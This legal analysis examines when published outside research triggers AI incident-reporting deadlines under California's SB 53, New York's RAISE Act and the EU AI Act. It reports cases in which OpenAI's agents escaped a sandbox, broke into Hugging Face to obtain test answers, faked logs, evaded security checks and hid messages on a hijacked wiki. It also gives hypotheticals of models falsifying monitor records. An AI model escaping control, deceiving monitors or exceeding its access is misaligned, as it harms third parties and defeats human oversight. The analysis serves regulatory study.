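# When published research makes an AI developer aware of a reportable incident

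## The reporting laws and how outside findings reach a developer

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority within a set time. That time runs from when the company knows about the incident, though each law describes this point in different words. Often a company's own staff will know first, from logs or internal tests, but sometimes the company learns of the incident from an outsider.

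Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a university researcher posts a paper which says that a released model hid part of its activity from its developer's monitoring system during ordinary work. Suppose also that the laws cover this kind of behaviour. An engineer at the developer reads the paper that day and mentions it to a colleague. The company's safety team looks into it later and reproduces the result on 22 February. If the reporting period began when the engineer read the paper, the report was due in New York on 4 February and in California on 16 February, before anyone at the company had confirmed the finding. If it began when the safety team reproduced the result, the report is due in New York on 25 February and in California on 9 March. The company has to choose between these readings, and no court appears to have ruled on which is correct.

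The paper in this example is an outside finding, meaning a claim about a developer's model, in any medium, from someone who does not work for the developer. A law's knowledge trigger is the wording that specifies what a developer must know before its time to report starts running. The reporting clock is the period from when the trigger is met to the deadline.

### The three regimes

California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used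 in later fine-tuning. Three of the four statutory categories of critical safety incident involve actual harm, and the other covers a model that deceives its own developer.

All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but under the statute only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

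New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) shares California's size thresholds and its four categories of incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the 72-hour deadline among the "marked" departures from California's law. Under the text in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the act applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI. As in California, only large frontier developers face penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

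The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the office's name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. By mid-November 2026, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, and the Attorney General had announced a separate enforcement unit. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares it with the other two.

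The EU AI Act covers a wider group. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm that results. These are the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could begin to enforce it, for instance by demanding information or access to a model, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

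The Act requires these providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines in days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that signatories can use to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that has not signed may show compliance by other means, and only the Act's deadline applies to it.

| Regime | Trigger words | Deadline | Recipient |
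|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days | Cal OES |
| California, imminent danger | "discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" that someone will die or be badly hurt | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
| New York, RAISE Act | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | 72 hours | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
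| New York, imminent danger | Same words as California | 24 hours | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | None stated | "without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Signatories "become aware" of their model's involvement in the incident | 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 days (serious cybersecurity breach), 10 days (death), 15 days (other serious harm) | Same as the AI Act |

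Wiley's lawyers read New York's two deadlines as cumulative, so a developer that alerts the police within 24 hours must still report to the state office within 72 hours. Both state laws let a developer amend a report when it discovers more, which makes it less risky to file early on incomplete facts. Each state office may also designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if the rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to report under the federal rule would follow that rule's trigger instead of the state's.

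### Four questions in every knowledge trigger

"Discovering", "determination", "reasonable belief" and "become aware" describe a person's state of mind, but the laws apply them to companies with thousands of employees. Each trigger is easier to handle as four questions.

1. *What event must have happened?* A developer can know everything about an episode and still have no clock running, because the episode is not of the reportable kind. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's position was that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. OpenAI has itself asked for a stronger law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Many research papers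 are further still from the threshold, since they describe what a model can do under test and no harm has followed.

2. *What must the developer know about the event?* The engineer in the example knew what the paper claimed. She may not have known that such behaviour falls into a statutory category, and it is open to argument whether a clock waits for that legal conclusion. A developer may also know of a harm without knowing that its model had a part in it, for example when another firm has built the model into a product under a different name.

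3. *How sure must the developer be?* Between reading a claim and confirming it lie several stages: finding it plausible, reproducing it, tracing the original episode in the company's own records. New York's text names a level of confidence, reasonable belief. California's has only the verb "discover".

4. *Who must know?* A company knows things through people. The legal rule by which an employee's or agent's knowledge counts as the company's is called imputation, and its limits decide whether one engineer's Monday reading matters at all.

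Answering one of these questions rarely settles the matter. A court might attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company but find that on 1 February she knew only that a stranger had made a claim. Or it might find that the paper was detailed enough to convince any competent reader, but that nobody whose knowledge counts as the company's had read it before the safety team did.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

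Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, and the difference matters most when a finding is public but the developer has not noticed it. If a customer tells a supermarket manager about a puddle in an aisle, the manager has actual knowledge of it. If nobody tells him, but the puddle has been there for three hours in an aisle that staff ought to check every thirty minutes, the shop may have constructive knowledge, meaning that a court treats it as if it had known because reasonable care would have revealed the puddle. If someone slips ten seconds after the spill, the shop has neither kind of knowledge.

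A developer has actual knowledge of a finding once its safety team has read the paper. It would have constructive knowledge of a paper that half the field had discussed for a month, even if nobody at the company had opened it. If only actual knowledge starts a reporting deadline, the developer in the second case has none, and a company that reads less will have fewer deadlines than one that reads carefully. If constructive knowledge is enough, the deadline may pass before anyone at the company has heard of the finding. Someone must decide afterward on which day a reasonable developer would have found that paper among the thousands that appear each month.

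Neither the California nor the New York reporting section uses "knew or should have known", the standard phrase legislators use when they want constructive knowledge to count. Its absence only modestly supports reading the triggers as actual knowledge, because courts sometimes read a standard of reasonable care into a plain verb. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the California Legislature listed the timely reporting of incidents among its findings.

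### How outside findings arrive

These laws put the duty to report on the developer alone, not on outside researchers, so much depends on how a researcher's finding reaches someone at the company.

A preprint, a research paper posted before peer review, usually contains the most evidence. It tends to name the model version, describe the method and give enough detail for the developer to try to repeat the experiment. But it isn't addressed to anyone, and its public date shows only when the developer could have read it. Blog posts work in much the same way. Security firms and independent testing groups often use them, some publishing full transcripts and others only a summary. Authors can revise a post without notice, which makes it harder to establish later what someone at the company would have seen on a given day.

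Social media posts appear sooner than preprints but give less detail. A typical post is a screenshot with a sentence of comment, often with no model version and no way to rule out a joke or a forgery. However, many employees of AI developers use the same platforms, and some reply. A reply from an engineer's account is dated proof that one person at the company saw the claim, which a preprint alone cannot provide.

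Press reports tend to reach a company twice, first when a reporter asks for comment and again when the article is published. The press office may therefore have the essential facts a day or more before publication, and before anyone on the safety team hears of them. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, are seldom the first to report an incident. They collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news, and group them by incident, which can connect scattered accounts that each seemed too minor to act on.

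Only private notice puts a finding directly in front of the developer. A researcher may write to an acquaintance on the staff, use a channel for reporting security flaws, or claim a bug bounty (a payment for reporting a fault). Both state laws guarantee a minimal version of this route. When a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a way for a natural person to communicate with the company. Neither statute specifies who must read the messages or how soon. A general customer-support form might satisfy the wording, and a message sent through it could take weeks to reach anyone able to judge it.

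The drafters of the EU code evidently expected information to arrive by several of these routes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, signatories monitor models after release through methods such as user feedback, dedicated reporting channels, bug bounties, and watching code repositories and social media. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. That makes outside findings about their models more likely.

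The last route bypasses the developer. Under both state laws, a member of the public can report a critical safety incident directly to the regulator, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already links to a confidential portal for these reports. The reporting mechanism must cover the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model, which an outsider often will not know. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and New York's office will have the same discretion. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California is making as implementation begins.

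Neither statute requires the regulator to forward a report from the public to the developer. The state could therefore hold a finding for weeks without the developer knowing about it and, if only actual knowledge counts, without the developer's reporting period starting. The researcher also can't easily find out what happened next. Both states exempt developers' incident reports from public records requests, and the annual summaries, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, will include only anonymized and aggregated incident information.

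## Which published findings describe a reportable incident

The example of the February 2027 paper was based on the assumption that the laws cover a model that hides activity from its developer's monitoring. Most published AI safety research describes findings that the laws would not cover.

### Tendencies and events

Many papers measure what a model tends to do. For example, a team might build a simulated office, give a model a task it can finish only by cheating, and find that the model switches off the office's activity log in 120 of 1,000 runs. That finding describes a tendency, whereas a customer's report that the same model switched off a real log on 3 March, while doing the customer's accounts, describes an event. One paper can contain both, and the reportable part of a long paper may be an anecdote in its introduction about the episode that prompted the research.

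The duty to report applies to events. In New York, the reporting period starts when a developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident "has occurred". A rate of 12 percent has no date to enter on either state's reporting form. Findings about a model's tendencies are relevant to other parts of the same laws. Large frontier developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. A good paper on a model's tendencies may give a developer reason to redo those assessments, but its findings, even if correct, do not by themselves start the reporting period.

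One of the statutory categories begins "A frontier model that uses deceptive techniques", which describes a model rather than an event. A regulator could argue that a model shown to deceive regularly qualifies even if nobody can point to a specific occasion. The word "incident" and the required date count against that argument. However, a test run is also an event, since a real model did something on a particular day, so a developer can't dismiss a finding just by calling it a test result.

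### The four categories in California and New York

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four categories of critical safety incident word for word. Illinois uses the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Two of the categories mention a model's weights or the loss of control over it. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights has the model, because weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output.

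| Category | Harm required | What an outside finding would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | Someone got at the weights, and a person died or suffered injury as a result |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | On the usual reading, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The model materially contributed to a disaster on this scale |
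| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | The developer or user lost control, and this caused the death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | None | The model deceived its developer outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The injury requirement excludes some findings that most people would call serious. If a security researcher shows that a stranger has copied a developer's weights, the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is injured. A slight injury to one person is enough, though. Neither statute defines "loss of control", so it is arguable whether the term covers an agent that kept running for ten minutes after being told to stop and delayed a patient's treatment.

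The threshold for catastrophic harm comes from the definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of the size in the table while doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. New York's text also excludes a fall in the value of a company's equity from property damage.

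The wording "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" leaves a small gap because it sets no minimum for the harm itself. A regulator might argue that lesser harm qualifies once such a risk has begun to come true. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, supports the stricter reading by describing the law as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages. A preprint is unlikely to be the first news of a disaster on that scale, so academic findings matter mainly for the category that requires no harm, which the Assembly's summary leaves out.

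### Deception, and tests designed to elicit it

A finding falls in the deception category only if the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. Many outside experiments don't meet this test, typically because the model deceives an invented employer or gets around a monitor that the researchers wrote. Experiments run through the developer's ordinary service are more likely to meet it, because the developer's real filters and logs are running, but outsiders can rarely see what those logs recorded.

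The behaviour must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". An evaluation is designed to elicit a behaviour if it is set up to bring that behaviour out, for instance by giving a model a strong reason to lie and an easy way to do it. Neither statute defines "evaluation" or specifies who must run one, so it is unclear whether an outside researcher's experiment falls within the exclusion.

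The wording favours applying the exclusion to evaluations by outside researchers. It refers to "an evaluation" without limiting it to the developer's own, and both laws mention third-party evaluators elsewhere, so the legislators knew that outsiders test models. The exclusion's probable purpose also supports this reading. If someone has worked for weeks to make a model lie, its lies are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, whether that person works for the developer or a university.

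The opposing argument is that the only outsiders the laws mention are evaluators who deal with the developer: those whose involvement it must describe in its transparency report, and those to whom it gives a model for testing. On this view, a researcher with a paid account is simply a customer, and a model that deceives its developer while serving a customer is in ordinary use. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally would support keeping the exclusion narrow. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss an embarrassing paper by calling the work an evaluation.

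The first reading fits the text better, but it does not excuse developers from reporting in every case, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a university group is measuring how well a model writes software and notices that the model has been falsifying the records its developer's monitor reads. Even if a benchmark run by outsiders is an "evaluation", the exclusion does not apply, because the test was not designed to bring out deception. An experiment that the exclusion covers can still lead to a report indirectly. Once the researchers have published how they provoked the behaviour, the developer can search its own records for the same pattern and may find an instance from ordinary use.

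The statutes do not state a baseline for the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a paper confirms a weakness already described in the developer's own risk assessment, so the risk is no greater than before. The researcher might answer that the assessment described the behaviour as rare and the paper shows it is common.

### The Hugging Face incident

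The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test case for these conditions so far. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from trying. It meant to keep the models in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the intrusion.

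Nobody was physically injured and the financial losses were limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena found each of its conditions uncertain that month. The models had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to pass their developer's test, which might be deception or only a thorough use of every available means. Public accounts did not yet show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The two lawyers thought the exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

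KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the opposite view, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The disagreement is over how broadly to read the phrase "this behavior". If it means misconduct in general, the exclusion covers hacking that occurs during a test of hacking skill. But Arnold and Llerena's reading is more natural, because the phrase grammatically refers back to deceptive techniques that subvert the developer's controls, and a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit those.

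They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. They wrote that autonomous hacking makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in capability, and that this episode was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. However, the statute's short list of catastrophic conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and the models had now done both against a real target. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether that demonstrates an increased risk of a disaster or only of more incidents like this one.

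Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, as Pho reported in Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended" to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. In the quoted statements, neither of them identified the condition that the incident failed to meet. The spokesperson's remark gives a reason the law might not cover a hack that hurt nobody, but it does not address deception or the exclusion for evaluations.

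Snow also answered before METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that had limited access from OpenAI, published their own account in late August. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. A faked activity log is much better evidence that an agent deceived a developer's monitoring than anything public in July. An outside finding can thus supply a condition that was missing when a developer classed a known incident as not reportable.

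The state gave its position in testimony and a press statement, neither of which binds a court. The Attorney General, who would have to bring any case, has announced an investigation into the hack. A developer with a similar incident could still cite Snow's words as a reason for not filing, but they would help less if the developer's own records showed falsified logs. New York's office will apply the same definition but is free to interpret it differently.

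### What counts as a serious incident in the European Union

The EU definition has a much lower threshold for harm and no category for deception. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of these harms, directly or indirectly:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
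- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death qualifies, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. If a model deceives its developer for a year and none of these harms follows, the developer has no serious incident to report. Ordinary academic work is most likely to meet the item on fundamental rights. If researchers give a model invented job applications and find that it rates women lower, they have found a tendency. If they find the same pattern in the decisions of a real employer that used the model, they may have documented an infringement of equality law against real applicants. A paper showing that a released model reveals private facts about living people could arguably document both a tendency and an infringement, since each disclosure during the experiment may itself infringe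 data protection law.

The definition of a serious incident refers to an AI *system*, while the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) falls on the provider of a general-purpose *model*. The Act distinguishes the two, and a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A provider might therefore argue that a finding about a bare model that researchers ran on their own equipment cannot describe a serious incident. That argument is fairly strong for laboratory results but weak when someone has been hurt, because harm from a model nearly always reaches people through a system built on it. It would also be hard to explain why the Act imposes the duty on model providers if the word "system" exempted them from it.

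Official guidance has not resolved the point. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. That draft covers the separate duty under Article 73 for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a provider to report a doubtful case.

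The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) avoids this difficulty by referring to the involvement of the signatory's model in an incident. Its harm classes mostly follow the Act's list, and the main addition is serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights by a thief or by the model itself. A theft of weights that hurts nobody is therefore reportable within five days for a signatory in Europe but not reportable in California. A provider that has not signed could object that a breach is a serious incident under the Act only if it leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). The code is voluntary, so it cannot add to that list for companies that have not signed it.

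The code also recognizes near misses, meaning situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a hospital's software agent orders a fatal dose and a nurse cancels it, the episode is a near miss and does not start a reporting deadline. If a pattern of near misses is connected to a later serious incident, signatories should include it in their report on that incident. Near misses can also be a reason to reassess a model's risks. Many alarming outside findings about real use will be near misses at most. An experiment with an imaginary hospital and an imaginary dose is not a near miss, because no patient was in danger.

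A second OpenAI incident shows how unclear the threshold for a reportable incident is. Outside researchers found that the company's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September 2026. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". In Europe, however, the Commission confirmed to reporters that OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm or explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

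The filing does not prove that the law required it. OpenAI may have classed the takeover of someone else's website as a cybersecurity breach, or it may have reported as a precaution while regulators were watching it closely. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concluded that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit cleanly into any of the code's classes. Still, an outside finding preceded a formal report in Europe, while the American definition offered no obvious basis for reporting.

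### Whether the AI Act's research exemption covers testing

The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits the code's cybersecurity class, but EU law applies to it less clearly because the models were under test. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August 2026 analysis for the German think tank CEP, Küsters argued that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The evaluation was internal, the model was unreleased, and on his reading Article 55 applies only to providers of models that are on the market. Küsters considers this a structural gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

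The Act's definitions give this view more support. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that by October other lawyers were also arguing that the research exemption put testing outside the Act, even as the Commission was sending information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

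The Commission takes a wider view of the Act. It told Soares, as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers' duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The code's commitment on incident reporting also covers the entire lifecycle. This view is persuasive for a model that its developer later releases, since the provider can then answer for what happened during development, but less so for a research model that never reaches anyone outside the company.

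Even then a provider cannot be sure of the exemption. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) used the Hugging Face case to argue that models never released publicly may still come under the Act. The law firm Weil reads the Act's recital 97 and the Commission's guidelines as leaving purely internal models out of scope only if they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect the rights of individuals. An internal model might fail the first condition if it helps to build a commercial one, and the second if it breaks into another company's servers and those servers hold personal data.

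Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. That exception would cover a planned trial more readily than a model's escape onto the internet, because the Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI never intended to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

Another weakness in OpenAI's position is that one of its two models that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available. An exclusion for testing before release does not obviously cover a released model. OpenAI's later technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to the internal research model, but the test under the code is involvement, which includes a smaller role.

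The Commission does not seem to regard testing as exempt in every case. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software libraries. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model its developer is still testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market.

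This dispute has little practical effect on most outside findings, because university researchers usually have access only to released models, and an exclusion for testing before release does not help the providers of those models. It matters when outsiders find traces of an unreleased model, as may have happened with the German wiki. The Next Web reported that, as of September, neither OpenAI nor the Commission had publicly addressed whether the argument about unreleased models applies to the agents that took over the wiki.

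## What "discovering" an incident means under California's SB 53

If an outside finding describes a critical safety incident, California's reporting deadline depends on when the developer discovers the incident. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a report to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The law uses the same verb for its 24-hour emergency deadline, which applies when a developer "discovers" that such an incident puts someone in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt.

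The act defines twelve terms, but "discover" is not one of them. The section's text in the legal database Counsel Stack matches what the governor signed, and the current proposals to amend SB 53 were still drafts at the start of December 2026.

Ordinary English doesn't settle whether someone who misidentifies what they find has discovered it. William Herschel is credited with discovering Uranus in 1781, although he announced it as a comet. Galileo recorded Neptune in 1612 but took it for a star, and he isn't credited with discovering it. Similarly, a developer that reads a correct paper about an incident but misjudges the paper might or might not have "discovered" the incident.

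"Discovering" has three plausible readings, which a fuller version of the February 2027 example can illustrate. Suppose the paper, a preprint, describes an episode on 12 January in which the model, while keeping a customer's books, falsified the records that its developer's monitor reads. Suppose also that the account is true, that the deception category covers the episode, and that the company knows whatever the head of its safety team knows.

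### Discovery as a conclusion

The narrowest reading starts the 15 days when the developer concludes that an incident occurred. The argument runs as follows:

1. What the developer must discover is "the critical safety incident", a term that the act defines by a set of legal conditions.
2. Nobody finds out that an event meets legal conditions without judging that it does.
3. The developer therefore discovers the incident on the day it makes that judgement.

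The section's provision on amended reports supports this reading. It applies to a developer that "discovers information about a critical safety incident", so the drafters had a phrase for learning facts but did not use it for the 15-day deadline. Cal OES must also ask on its reporting form why the incident qualifies, which a developer will struggle to explain before deciding that it does. The act's whistleblower provisions protect an employee who takes a concern to a colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the reported issue, which suggests that someone can receive a report of a problem before discovering it. However, that phrase is standard wording from California's general whistleblower law, and the drafters probably did not choose it with deadlines in mind.

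If the head of safety reads the preprint on 1 February and concludes on 22 February that it describes a critical safety incident, the report is due on 9 March. If nobody reads the preprint, or she reads it and dismisses it for whatever reason, the reporting period does not start.

The best objection to this reading is that it would let the developer set its own deadline. A company that spent six months on legal review would still be on time, and one that never finished its review would never have to report. That is hard to reconcile with the California Legislature's finding that timely reporting is "essential" if authorities are to learn promptly of emerging risks. The act does not say that the developer must decide in good faith and without delay, although a defender of this reading could propose that limit. The argument from the form is also weaker than it looks, because a developer needs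 its reasons only by the day it files, which may be two weeks after the reporting period begins.

### Discovery as knowledge of the facts

A driver who knows that she has hit a cyclist has discovered the accident, even if she believes that the law doesn't require her to report it. The same idea gives a second reading of SB 53:

1. The statute determines which events are critical safety incidents, and the developer's opinion does not change the answer.
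2. A company that knows the facts that make an event a critical safety incident knows of the incident, even if it uses another name for it.
3. The company has 15 days in which to classify the event, and it can amend its report afterwards.
4. The clock therefore starts when the company knows the facts.

On this reading, it matters why a developer dismissed a paper. If the head of safety accepts that the model falsified the records but decides that this was not deception, the reporting period runs despite her mistake about the law. If she thinks the researchers invented the episode, she doesn't know the facts, because a person cannot know something she disbelieves. A developer that suspects a paper is right and avoids opening its own logs to stay ignorant would be an exception, because courts in many areas of law treat such deliberate avoidance as knowledge.

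A preprint that nobody at the company has read does not start the reporting period. A developer that has only read the preprint knows only that somebody has made a claim. How soon it learns the facts depends largely on the evidence in the paper. If the preprint lists request identifiers that an engineer can match to the company's logs within an hour, the developer may know the facts on 1 February, and its report is due on 16 February. If the researchers withheld the customer's name and tracing the episode takes three weeks, the report is due on 9 March.

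This reading is difficult to apply to the deception category because whether falsified records demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a judgement. A developer that has not made that judgement could say that it does not yet know everything that makes the event an incident. Arnold and Llerena make a related criticism of the state laws. They point out that nobody may be able to tell whether an episode involved deception or increased risk without the information that incident reports are supposed to produce. One answer is that the developer need only know the facts on which the judgement rests. The objection is much weaker where someone has been hurt, because an injury and a loss of control are easier to recognize.

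### Discovery as what diligence would have revealed

The widest reading would count constructive knowledge:

1. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is prompt warning.
2. A developer that fails to look into credible claims about its model defeats that purpose as surely as one that hides what it knows.
3. Courts interpreting some other laws treat a fact as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it.
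4. A developer therefore discovers an incident on the day a diligent developer would have found out about it.

Other parts of the act give this reading some support. The Legislature's findings mention developers "taking due care". Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents.

On this reading, dismissing the preprint by honest mistake would not excuse a developer for failing to report on time. If a reasonable check of the logs would have confirmed the episode by 5 February, the report was due on 20 February. If nobody at the company read the preprint or knew of the episode, but a court decided that a careful developer would have found the preprint and checked it by 10 February, the report would have been due on 25 February.

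That result is the strongest reason to reject the reading, since a company cannot report an event it has never heard of. When courts apply constructive discovery to time limits for lawsuits, a person who waited too long loses a claim. Here the developer would owe a penalty for failing to send a document that it had no reason to write. The rest of the act also counts against the reading. It protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer broke the law, and it excuses false statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The drafters included reasonableness standards in those provisions but not in the reporting deadline. Even the reference to due care is ambiguous. In the finding, the Legislature describes its aim as more transparency and adds that safety will also depend on developers' care, which suggests that the act leaves some of that care to them.

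### How the readings compare

| What happened to the preprint | Conclusion | Knowledge of the facts | Diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read it and believed it | Clock starts when they decide the event qualifies | Clock starts when they know the event occurred | Clock starts when a careful developer would have known, if that is earlier |
| Staff believed it but decided the event did not qualify | No clock | Clock runs | Clock runs |
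| Staff honestly thought it false | No clock | No clock | Clock starts when a reasonable check would have confirmed it |
| Nobody read it | No clock | No clock | Clock starts when a careful developer would have read and checked it |

The section is best read to mean that a developer discovers an incident when it knows the facts. This reading explains why the section allows 15 days to report and provides for an amended report. It also doesn't let the developer choose its own deadline or add a standard of care that the drafters left out. The reading is weakest in the deception category, where most outside findings would fall, because a developer that had investigated promptly and was still undecided about catastrophic risk would have a credible defence. No official is known to have adopted any of the three readings.

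The possible discovery dates can be close together, as they were in the Hugging Face break-in. If the hack had been reportable, OpenAI's report would have been due by 5 August 2026, because OpenAI knew the facts by 21 July, when it named its own models as the attackers. On the diligence reading, the reporting period could have started by 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in, if a check of OpenAI's test records would have revealed the connection. Cal OES did not need to choose between these dates because it considered the hack not reportable.

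### The legislative record

The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, puts the deadline at "within 15 days of the incident", which appears at first to contradict the statute. Taken literally, that would have made the report on the bookkeeping episode due on 27 January, five days before the preprint appeared. A regulator might cite the synopsis as a sign that legislators expected little delay between an incident and its report, which would favour the diligence reading.

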